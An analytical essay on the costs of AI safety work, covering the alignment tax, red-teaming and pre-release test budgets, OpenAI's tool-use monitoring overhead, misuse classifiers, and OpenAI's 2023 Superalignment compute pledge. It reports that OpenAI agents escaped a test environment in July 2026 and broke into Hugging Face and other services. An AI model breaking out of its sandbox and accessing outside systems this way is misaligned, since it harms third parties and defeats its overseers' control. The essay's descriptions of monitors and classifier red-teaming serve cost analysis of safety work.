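InstructGPT is the classic evidence that alignment work can pay for itself. OpenAI's contractors preferred its answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full-size GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done.

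A smaller model also saves computing every time a customer uses it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so replacing a 175-billion-parameter model with a 1.3-billion-parameter one saves about 347 billion operations per token. Aligning the largest version took 65 petaflop/s-days, or 5.6 billion trillion operations. At the same utilisation, the small model would save that much after about 16 billion tokens (calculated). DeepSeek's models generated ten times that many tokens in one day in February 2025.

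This calculation assumes that customers would accept the small model in place of the large one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* equates the small model's advantage on three benchmarks to more than 130 times as much training compute, but reports little or no improvement on other language tests. Contractors' preferences also don't show how much customers would pay.

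Alignment work can also make a product worse. InstructGPT's training initially lowered its scores on some reading and translation tests, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text into the training. In the August 2026 study, the best methods for all ten failures lowered the models' scores for following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The study still accepted these methods because its test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance. If customers notice such a drop, the net cost of alignment work is higher than the gross cost.

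For a product with large sales, these effects can matter far more than the price of the chips. A change of 0.01% in Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would be $1.7 million, about 19 times the $88,700 cost of the two week-long runs. An analyst who can't tell whether a project raised or lowered revenue by that much can't say whether it cost the company money overall.

### Research that earns nothing yet

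Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not directly address problems that would arise only with AI systems more capable than people. Critics of the idea that alignment pays for itself can point to this gap. Research on a danger that no current model poses brings in no sales now, so its net cost this year equals its gross cost.

Anthropic's April experiment, for example, studied how a weak model can train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems that surpass them. The score was the share of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability that the training recovered. Two researchers had reached 23% in seven days, and the agents reached 97%. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. The $18,000 bought knowledge about a research method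 and perhaps a better way to run the next experiment, but it didn't lead to a better product.

Commercial alignment work may also help with later risks. Ouyang and colleagues note that several proposals for aligning more capable systems use the same kind of training as InstructGPT. Research on later risks may also become useful to customers. An analyst could estimate the expected return on that research by multiplying its chance of success by what success would be worth to the company.

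Almost any cost looks worthwhile if the possible benefit is large enough. By the earlier estimate, a one-month delay would cost Anthropic about $4.75 billion, so the April experiment would pay for itself if it had a one in 264,000 chance of preventing such a delay. Nobody can estimate a chance that small, so the calculation doesn't help distinguish good projects from poor ones.

Publishing research also limits the company's return on it. Google released the Gemma Scope autoencoders publicly, and Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks. Competitors can benefit from this work without paying for the chips used to produce it. A project with a high net cost to the company may still greatly benefit the public.

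### Dividing a cost between safety and product

A training run often serves both safety and the product. Suppose a company needs 80,000 GPU-hours to make a model helpful and 50,000 to make it refuse dangerous requests, but only 100,000 to do both together. The combined run saves 30,000 GPU-hours because the two aims share much of the work. The table shows four ways to divide the 100,000 GPU-hours between the two aims, using these assumed figures and a price of $2.75 per GPU-hour.

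| Rule | Safety GPU-hours | Product GPU-hours | Cost of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pays for all it would need alone | 20,000 | 80,000 | $55,000 |
| Safety and product split the shared work equally | 35,000 | 65,000 | $96,000 |
| Each pays in proportion to what it would need alone | 38,500 | 61,500 | $106,000 |
| Safety pays for all it would need alone | 50,000 | 50,000 | $137,500 |

Every rule accounts for the same 100,000 GPU-hours. Both aims need the 30,000 shared hours, so someone has to choose how to assign them, and no fact about the chips determines which rule is right.

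The most suitable rule can depend on the decision. If the company will train the model for customers anyway, only the extra hours count, as with the mixed work discussed earlier, and the opportunity cost of safety is $55,000. If it is considering a safety-only version for outside researchers, the relevant cost is $137,500. An equal split of the shared work is convenient for annual reports, where the safety and product totals have to add up, but it doesn't show what the company would save by cancelling either one.

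The analyst has to divide the returns on the same basis as the costs. An analyst who charges safety only for its extra 20,000 GPU-hours should credit it only with what those hours added. Crediting it with all of InstructGPT's popularity while charging most of the training to the product would make safety look far more profitable than it was.

### What more computing would buy

The two week-long runs provide some of the best recent evidence on the returns to extra safety computing. Chen and colleagues scored each attempt on ten kinds of harmful behaviour. A method that closed a fifth of the gap to perfect behaviour on each of the ten would score about 20. The table shows the extra computing cost, at $2.75 per GPU-hour, for each point of improvement in the best acceptable score. The two models' scores are not directly comparable because they start from different baselines.

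| Part of the run | GPU-hours | Smaller model: gain | Cost per point | Larger model: gain | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | 192 | 11.19 | $47 | 4.18 | $126 |
| Rest of the first day | 2,112 | 5.94 | $980 | 16.01 | $360 |
| Second and third days | 4,608 | 1.12 | $11,300 | 18.47 | $690 |
| Last four days | 9,216 | 3.36 | $7,500 | 0 | – |

Progress on the smaller model became much more expensive after the first day. Progress on the larger model stayed fairly cheap until the third day and then stopped. The last 80 hours of the larger model's run used 7,680 GPU-hours, worth about $21,000, on 112 attempts that produced no improvement.

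Both a shortage of chips and excessive refusals limited the agents' results. On the smaller model, the agents found a method that scored 48.02, more than twice the best acceptable score of 21.61, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the trained model also refused too many harmless requests. More computing power would help only if the agents could find a method that avoided this trade-off.

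More attempts also can't make up for a poor choice of methods. In a separate test on flattery, agents limited to basic training by example closed at most 4.5% of the gap, although they proposed more methods than any other group. Agents that could use any training method reached 26.4%. Each group ran only once, so the exact difference is uncertain.

Even a higher score may not mean a much safer model. Chen and colleagues audited four methods against deception and four against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. Methods in the middle of the rankings achieved nearly all the safety improvement of the best ones. The benchmarks may have reached their limit, the small models may have had little room left to improve, or each further gain may need several times more computing than the last. Eight audits are too few to tell which explanation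 is right.

Research on harder problems could use far more chips. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each trial took eight H100s for three days, 150 trials would use 86,400 GPU-hours and cost $238,000 at $2.75 per GPU-hour, compared with $206 for 150 half-hour trials on one chip. A developer with a large safety budget could run the longer experiments, but no one has published evidence of how much safer they would make its models.

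People may also be unable to check the results fast enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic also suggests that evaluating research may become a bigger constraint than producing ideas. In the August study, every agent wrote a short paper about each method before training. If a researcher on $150 an hour spent 30 minutes reading each of the 1,601 papers, the review would cost about $120,000, roughly 55 times as much as the chips used to train the models.

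## Costing red-teaming, pre-release tests and monitoring

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks, and whether people can talk it into helping with them. Most of the computing goes into running the model, so a tester can build a budget from the amount of text the model reads and writes:

cost = versions × (tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token + grading) + idle reserve

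The versions are the successive copies of the model that go through the tests, since a developer may keep training the model during testing. The idle reserve is the value of chip time that the developer reserves for testers but that goes unused. The token price already covers the hours when the reserved chips are busy, so adding the value of the whole reservation would count those hours twice.

### Filling in the budget

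The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many of these quantities for its tests of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks. Each model attempted each task five times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, for a total of 350 attempts and at most 875 million tokens per model. In a longer test, the model tries to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Models generally got 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each. A full run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85, so 10 would cost about $850 (calculated).

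Using the wrong token price can greatly inflate such a budget. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley examines an estimate of $12,500 for one 100-million-token run on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The estimate prices every token at $125 per million, the rate for text the model writes, although text it reads costs only $25. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) notes that Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. A run with the same mix of tokens would therefore cost about $425 (calculated), or 3.4% of the estimate.

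The Opus runs averaged 85 cents per million tokens, well below even the $5 that these prices imply for reading. This is probably because an agent rereads its own earlier work at every step, and developers, as DeepSeek does, charge much less for text they have already processed.

Testers repeat each task because a model may succeed only occasionally. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed the network attack in three of 10 runs. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester would have had a 70% chance of missing the ability with a single run and about a 3% chance with 10. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of 10 on average, a tester needs 29 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success (calculated).

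The token limit also affects a test's results and cost. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the testing company Irregular gave models much higher limits than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run still cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens per attempt (calculated).

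Irregular suggests choosing the token limit by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the limit is raised, this cost first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because the model uses tokens on attempts it has already ruined. The lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attacker would have to spend. To rule out an ability, a developer has to test with a higher limit than the one that gives this lowest cost.

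Tests that find nothing are the most expensive, because the model uses up its allowance on every failed attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives unusually clear figures, but they are for a test of mathematical capability and are useful here only for scale. In the official run, published on September 1, each of five models got one attempt at each of 68 unsolved problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems for roughly $20,000 in total. The other four models solved none, so each would have cost about as much, bringing the total for all five to about $100,000 (calculated).

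Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. All its attempts together cost more than $220,000. The successful ones cost less than $5,400 in total, so more than 97% of the money was spent on failed attempts. Developers testing for dangerous abilities hope the model will fail, so they should budget for every attempt to use the full token limit.

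Grading can take a little computing power or a lot. A program checks the Erdős proofs automatically. But in Anthropic's tests of its defences against misuse, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) used AI models to write a marking scheme for each dangerous question, then made several more model calls to score each answer.

When people do the red-teaming, labour can cost more than computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the company's newest defence, over more than 1,700 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, their time would be worth $255,000. If each attempt used 5,000 tokens at $25 per million, running the model would cost about $25,000. Red-teamers had also sent about 1.5 million queries to three earlier designs, which would add $186,000 in model costs on the same assumptions (all totals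 calculated). Each redesign needed another round of tests, so the formula multiplies by the number of versions.

### What a list price measures

For an outside tester who pays list prices, the opportunity cost is the full bill, because the money could have paid for other tests. A developer that runs the same test on its own chips doesn't pay the profit margin included in those prices. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites a December 2025 report by The Information that OpenAI earned a 70% margin over its internal computing costs, up from 52% a year earlier. At that margin, $100 of tokens cost OpenAI about $30. The earlier figures for Anthropic suggest a cost closer to $15. An independent tester may therefore pay three to seven times as much as the developer for the same tokens.

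The developer saves the profit margin in its list price only if it had no better use for the chips. If its tests displace paying customers, the opportunity cost is close to the list price minus discounts and resellers' fees.

This difference also affects who should pay for outside tests. Giving a tester $100,000 of tokens might cost a developer with spare capacity only $15,000 to $30,000, while a grant to buy the same tokens would cost the full $100,000.

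If an unreleased model has no list price yet, Epoch AI recalculates the spending once it knows the actual prices, and counts a problem as solved only if the solution still cost no more than $300 (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

### A full campaign

The table shows the cost of a campaign of 300 tasks. That is about three times as many as in AISI's full set of 96 short hacking tasks, so that the campaign can also cover other dangers such as biological weapons. The token prices are the averages estimated above for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and idle chips cost $2.75 per GPU-hour, the middle H100 rate for October 2026. The other inputs are assumptions, and all the totals are calculated from these inputs.

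| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 300 |
| Attempts per task | 5 | 10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 10 million | 50 million |
| Price per million tokens | $0.85 | $4.25 |
| Running every test once through | $12,750 | $637,500 |
| Grading (10% or 50% extra) | $1,275 | $318,750 |
| Model versions tested | 2 | 5 |
| Cost for all versions | $28,050 | $4.78 million |
| Idle reserve | 8,400 GPU-hours, $23,100 | 360,000 GPU-hours, $990,000 |
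| Total | about $51,000 | about $5.8 million |

The high total is more than 100 times the low one, although every input except the idle reserve differs by a factor of five or less. So an analyst who knows only that a company "tested the model thoroughly" can't say much about the cost. If tokens cost the developer 30% of their list price, as reported for OpenAI, the totals fall to about $32,000 and $2.4 million.

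Even the high total is small compared with the cost of training. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, by the earlier estimate. If a single model's final run cost $100 million, the campaign would add between 0.05% and 5.8% to that cost. The upper figure falls to 2.4% at the developer's own token cost, which is the fairer comparison because the training estimate also excludes a seller's margin.

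The time tests take could matter much more than the tokens. The earlier estimate of $4.75 billion for a month's delay at Anthropic comes to about $158 million a day. Even if better models explained only a quarter of the company's growth and the delay mattered for only six months, each day of delay would cost about $20 million, more than three times the cost of the whole high campaign (calculated). These losses arise only if the release waits for the tests, and a developer can run many tests while it finishes other work.

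Running tests in parallel shortens the wait. Bowley reports that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 took around 10 hours. At that speed, one pass through the high campaign would take 15,000 hours if the runs were done one after another, or a day if 625 were done at once. A developer in a hurry therefore has good reason to keep chips in reserve, even if they sit idle between model versions.

### Outside evaluators and the growing cost of frontier tests

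Some tests also need chips for the experiments the model runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents perform long tasks, counts the cost of tokens, experiments and human labour. In one of its tests, agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder reports that METR tested six AI models and allowed up to $10,000 in computing and operating costs per run. One run for each model would cost at most $60,000 (calculated).

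METR also pays people to do the tasks, so that it knows how long each one takes. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, a METR researcher said this had cost tens of thousands of dollars for its main set of tasks, possibly low hundreds of thousands, though he wasn't sure. He said that creating the tasks cost even more. That labour could easily cost more than all the computing in the low campaign. Its cost also grows as models improve, because testers need harder and longer tasks. Paying three people $150 an hour each to attempt a 40-hour task costs $18,000 (calculated).

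The cost of running the models on longer tasks seems to grow roughly in line with the cost of human labour. Using METR's data, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that among tasks the models completed, longer ones didn't cost more relative to human labour than shorter ones. Precise costs are scarce. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for them, it explained that the relevant spending is hard to isolate because its main results show the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost.

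Testing the newest models has become much more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used token counts and prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate the cost of running three benchmarks, in science, mathematics and software engineering. Reaching a given score became about 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, but testing whichever model held the record became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because further improvements took larger models and longer reasoning. In the paper's example, if tokens become 10 times cheaper but a better score takes 100 times as many, the cost still rises tenfold.

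At those rates, a $20,000 test would cost between $60,000 and $360,000 a year later. This range is only a rough forecast, because the data include just five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Across all the models, the average cost of a run stayed flat or rose. The trend for record-setting models is more relevant to safety tests, because a developer has to test the model it is about to release, which may be the best available.

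Epoch AI's $300 limit avoids this growth in cost, but tests with a fixed limit may reveal less and less of what new models can do. AISI considers 2.5 million tokens relatively low, and expects performance on its simulated networks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

A large developer can absorb rising test costs more easily than an outside tester. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. If a dollar bought the same amount of computing throughout, tests that became three times as expensive each year would have taken a shrinking share of that power, while tests that became 18 times as expensive would have taken about 4.5 times the share each year. University groups' budgets don't grow at a comparable rate. Gundlach and colleagues say that running some models on the software benchmark already costs thousands of dollars, and they ask testers to publish what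 they spend.

### What OpenAI's 20% covers

Monitoring uses computing power for as long as a developer keeps running the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it.

The system starts with small detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to AI investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning in stages that each use more computing than the last. The amount of computing needed therefore depends on how often the detectors flag a possible problem and how much material the investigators have to process. OpenAI says this amount varies substantially between workloads, so 20% is an estimated average.

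OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since August 7, OpenAI has also required it whenever Astra runs with tools. The requirement doesn't cover research that uses no tools, or customers' use of older models.

Even in a training run that OpenAI monitors, the 20% applies to only part of the computing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the figure as an extra 20% on aspects of training. In reinforcement learning, the developer runs the model to produce practice attempts, then updates it using their scores. If each step takes half the computing, monitoring the attempts adds 10% to the whole run, so applying the 20% to the whole run would double the estimate.

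OpenAI didn't say what share of its total computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. The table shows the monthly cost for three assumed shares. It uses the October 2026 H100 rate of $2.75 an hour and Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet in December 2025, which could provide about 1.25 billion H100-equivalent hours in 30 days. The fleet has probably grown since that estimate, so the true cost for each share is likely higher.

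| Monitored inference as a share of the fleet | Monitoring as a share of the fleet | Monitoring in 30 days | Cost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 2.5 million GPU-hours | $6.9 million |
| 5% | 1% | 12.5 million GPU-hours | $34.5 million |
| 20% | 4% | 50.1 million GPU-hours | $138 million |

At a 20% overhead, monitoring could take at most 16.7% of OpenAI's total computing (0.2 ÷ 1.2), and only if every chip either ran a monitored model or monitored one. This overhead is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its secured compute.

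Even if only 1% of the fleet runs monitored models, a month of monitoring uses more computing power than the test campaign does in the high estimate. Monitoring is also harder to move to quiet hours than testing, because OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects a problem. The monitors therefore need chips whenever the models they check are running.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass this cost on to customers, because it comes from internal research. The chips would otherwise most likely have gone to more research. In that case, the opportunity cost is the value of that research, which is subject to the uncertainty described earlier.

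### Why misuse classifiers became cheaper

The published overheads of misuse classifiers fell sharply between 2025 and 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described Anthropic's first design, which used separate models to check what customers asked and what Claude answered. Anthropic later put that design's overhead at 23.7%. In another Anthropic test, using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

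A later design checked each answer together with the question. It caught more attacks but made the safeguards about 50% more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues then cut the cost by checking conversations in two stages. A small classifier checked every conversation and sent about 10% to a classifier that cost three times as much. For every $1 spent on the small classifier, the larger one added an average of 30 cents, compared with $3 if it had checked every conversation (calculated). More efficient software and newer models reduced the cost further.

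The final design replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on internal activity the main model has already produced, so it needs almost no extra computing. The table compares the designs on a common basis. The two middle figures are calculated from the reported ratios of computing use, and are approximate because the designs didn't all protect the same model.

| Misuse classifier | Date of publication | Extra computing |
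|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of questions and answers | February 2025 | 23.7% |
| One check of the whole conversation | January 2026 | about 36% |
| Two-stage check | January 2026 | about 7% |
| Two-stage check with probes | January 2026 | about 1% |

The savings are large for a company with many customers. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic used about 1.4 billion GPU-hours to serve customers in the first half of 2026. If classifiers had covered all of that work, a 23.7% overhead would have used 332 million GPU-hours, worth $912 million at $2.75 per GPU-hour. A 1% overhead would have used 14 million, worth $39 million (calculated). Research that reduces a safeguard's overhead can save many times more computing power than it uses, at least if the company would otherwise have used the version with the higher overhead.

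The 1% overhead depends on which model the classifier protects. Anthropic's figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model that takes a lot of computing to run. If the same classifier protected a model that needed a fifth as much computing, the overhead could be nearly 5%, although a probe on a smaller model would also need less.

Developers also report overheads on different bases. In October 2025, OpenAI said that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, which is an overhead of up to 19% on the compute used for other work. That is close to the 20% for OpenAI's internal monitoring, but safety reasoning checked the output of products such as the video generator Sora 2, while the internal monitors follow agents that use tools over long sessions. Neither figure is evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are less efficient than Anthropic's classifiers, which look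 for a narrower set of dangers in conversations.

### The cost of investigating a failure

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI told a security conference on August 5 that it had used 3 million GPU-hours to investigate. It had AI models search more than 7 billion log entries, which works out at about 1.5 GPU-seconds per entry (calculated).

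Three AI infrastructure experts told Forlini that this computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, and she considers about $7 million a safe guess. The low end is for older H100s and the high end for newer Blackwell chips. The $4 million, $7 million and $15 million figures work out to $1.33, $2.33 and $5.00 per GPU-hour. The investigation would have cost $8.3 million at the October 2026 H100 rate of $2.75, and $17 million at August's B200 rate of $5.65 (all calculated). The $4 million estimate looks low, because $1.33 is about a third less than the $2.03 that OpenAI seems to have paid for an average H100-equivalent hour in 2025.

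OpenAI may not have spent any extra money, because it could have taken the chips from its research budget. An OpenAI engineer said at the conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". If the lost research was worth 10 cents to $13 per GPU-hour, the range estimated earlier for Anthropic, the cost would be between $300,000 and $39 million.

Avoiding an investigation that uses 3 million GPU-hours would not by itself justify much monitoring. At an overhead of 20%, the same GPU-hours could monitor 15 million GPU-hours of inference, or about 1.2% of what OpenAI's December 2025 fleet could supply in a month. If the company monitored that much each month solely to avoid investigations, it would have to prevent one of this size every month to save as much computing power as it used. The case for monitoring has to include the other losses from a failure.

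Those losses are harder to price. OpenAI says that securing its research systems after the incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Forlini expects OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect its share price when it goes public. By July 28, OpenAI had found that its agents had broken into four other services. The companies running those services and Hugging Face presumably had to investigate and repair their systems, and the $4 million to $15 million doesn't include that work.

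## What OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute was worth

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem, but gave no number of chips, dollar value or schedule. At the late-2023 price of a one-year H100 contract, the promise was worth about $1.05 billion if OpenAI meant a fifth of its chips for all four years, and about $260 million if it meant a fifth of one year's computing spread over four. Both figures assume OpenAI had 50,000 H100-equivalents, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

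### What OpenAI promised

The words "to date" meant that the 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 5, 2023. OpenAI used them twice in the announcement, but other accounts soon left them out. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also left them out when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

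"Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or it could also include chips that Microsoft, its cloud provider, had agreed to supply but hadn't yet installed. The difference was large in mid-2023 because Microsoft was replacing one generation of machines with a much bigger one.

OpenAI promised the computing power "over the next four years," which could mean at least three schedules. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth.

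The table shows the total for each schedule per 10,000 chips in the July 2023 fleet. The $2 price is illustrative. The last schedule uses 2% for three years and 14% in the fourth, so that the four shares add up to 20%.

| Schedule | Chips set aside per 10,000 | GPU-hours over four years | Value at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 2,000 | 70 million | $140 million |
| 5% in every year | 500 | 17.5 million | $35 million |
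| 2% for three years, then 14% | 200, then 1,400 | 17.5 million | $35 million |

The plainest reading is 20% in every year, because people would normally expect a company that dedicates a fifth of its chips to a project for four years to leave them there. But OpenAI's research plan somewhat supports a reading in which the 20% starts late. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, and OpenAI would then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. That plan would need far more chips in the fourth year than in the first.

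It is also unclear who was to receive the computing power. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but said it expected many teams to contribute. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it wrote that the commitment applied to "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team". The original announcement supports the claim that the computing power was for more than one team better than the claim that it was for safety work across the company. It promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent AI, and described the new team's work as additional to what OpenAI already did to make products such as ChatGPT safe.

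The broader reading could make the promise much cheaper. Suppose 20% of the fleet was 10,000 H100-equivalents and OpenAI already used 4,000 for other safety work. If those 4,000 count, OpenAI has to allocate only 6,000 more, and the extra cost over four years at $3 per GPU-hour is $631 million instead of $1.05 billion (calculated from assumed numbers).

### How many chips OpenAI had in July 2023

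OpenAI didn't publish a chip count with its promise, so outsiders have to estimate one from later figures. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer puts the company's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 (Friar, 2026). Epoch AI takes the first figure to describe the end of 2023 and converts it into about 103,000 H100-equivalents. The true number could be a quarter higher or lower because of rounding alone, since 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25.

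By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2024. If it grew at the same rate in the second half of 2023, OpenAI had about 53,000 H100-equivalents at the start of July 2023.

Electricity use gives a rough check. OpenAI's power use tripled in 2024, and if it grew at the same rate in 2023, it was about 115 megawatts that July. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts server power at 812.5 watts per A100, plus about 14% for other equipment. If almost all of OpenAI's chips were still A100s, 115 megawatts would have run about 125,000 of them, or about 42,000 H100-equivalents at a third of an H100 each. The two results are close enough to use 50,000 as a middle estimate, but they share the same starting figure, so an error in it would make both wrong.

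A reasonable low estimate of OpenAI's compute is 25,000 H100-equivalents, or 75,000 A100s. TechSpot, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft used tens of thousands of A100s to build the machine that trained ChatGPT, and OpenAI needed more chips to serve its customers.

The high estimate assumes that "secured" also covers the chips Microsoft delivered in the next six months, since OpenAI had probably arranged for most of them by July. Including them brings the total to about 100,000. Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers* collects public statements by Microsoft executives, which show that the company delivered the machine for training GPT-4 in 2022 and was building a larger one for OpenAI's next models in 2023. In November 2023, Microsoft tested 14,400 H100s that it described as only a slice of the new system.

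OpenAI could have secured even more under contracts for 2024, but Microsoft's supply limits how much more OpenAI could have received in 2023. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a LessWrong post, uses an estimate that Microsoft got about 150,000 H100s that year. Adding all of them to the 50,000 gives an extreme upper figure of 200,000. The real number was surely lower, because Microsoft had other customers and some of those H100s were already in the July fleet.

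All these estimates include the chips that OpenAI rented from Microsoft, which were nearly all the chips it had. They probably exclude the chips that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. Epoch AI thinks those could have added as much as about 25% to the total, but OpenAI may not have been able to move them to research, so they are a poor basis for a research promise.

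### The promise in dollars

The table shows the value of the promise at the low, middle and high H100 rates given earlier for the second half of 2023. All totals are calculated and cover four years from July 2023.

| Schedule and July 2023 fleet in H100-equivalents | GPU-hours | At $2.65 | At $3.00 | At $6.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year, 25,000 | 175 million | $464 million | $526 million | $1.16 billion |
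| 20% in every year, 50,000 | 350 million | $929 million | $1.05 billion | $2.31 billion |
| 20% in every year, 100,000 | 701 million | $1.86 billion | $2.10 billion | $4.63 billion |
| 5% in every year, 25,000 | 44 million | $116 million | $131 million | $289 million |
| 5% in every year, 50,000 | 88 million | $232 million | $263 million | $578 million |
| 5% in every year, 100,000 | 175 million | $464 million | $526 million | $1.16 billion |

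Leaving most of the computing until the fourth year gives the same totals as using 5% every year. The $6.60 rate is best treated as an upper limit because it partly reflects posted prices, which a customer committing to thousands of chips for four years would never have paid. In the other two columns, the schedule and the size of the fleet each change the total by a factor of four, while the choice between the two contract prices changes it by 13%.

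Converting everything to H100s understates what the promise was worth at the time, because the older A100s cost more for the same amount of computing. If OpenAI's fleet consisted of 150,000 A100s, a fifth of them would have supplied 1.05 billion A100-hours over four years, worth $1.63 billion at the estimated 2023 rate of $1.55 an hour.

OpenAI may have paid about that price. Willison (2024) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI rented the equivalent of 350,000 A100s from Microsoft, used about 290,000 of them for ChatGPT, and had $4 billion in costs for serving customers. If the $4 billion was a year's bill, the price per A100-hour was $1.30 if it covered the whole cluster, or $1.57 if it covered only the ChatGPT chips (both calculated).

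Rents fell after 2023, so keeping the promise cost less than it would have at 2023 prices. One-year H100 contracts cost very roughly $2.30 an hour in the second year of the promise and $2.00 in the third, and completed rentals were at $2.74 early in the fourth. At these prices, 20% of a 50,000-chip fleet for four years comes to about $880 million, instead of $1.05 billion at the 2023 rate. The 2023 rate is still the right one for judging how much OpenAI thought it was offering.

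A fifth of all the compute OpenAI went on to acquire would have been worth far more than a fifth of what it had in July 2023. Between then and the end of 2025, its fleet supplied about 10 billion H100-equivalent hours, assuming steady percentage growth between Epoch AI's year-end estimates. A fifth of that is 2 billion hours, worth $6 billion at $3 an hour. A fifth of the July 2023 fleet supplied 219 million hours over the same period, worth $657 million. If the fleet triples each year from the end of 2025 until July 2027, a fifth of the four-year total would be worth about $41 billion, almost forty times the value of a fifth of the July 2023 fleet over those four years. Readers who missed the words "to date" could therefore have overestimated the promise by that factor.

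### What else the chips could have done

If OpenAI had kept the promised chips, it could have used them for its customers or its other research.

Friar reports annualised revenue of $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. The table divides each figure by the GPU-hours that OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year could supply in a year. The last column is based on the assumption that half the fleet served customers. Epoch AI thinks this share was about right for 2025, and the 290,000 A100s that ran ChatGPT in mid-2024 were also about half of OpenAI's estimated fleet.

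| End of year | H100-equivalents | Revenue per GPU-hour, whole fleet | Revenue per GPU-hour of serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | $2.22 | $4.43 |
| 2024 | 386,000 | $1.77 | $3.55 |
| 2025 | 1.74 million | $1.31 | $2.62 |

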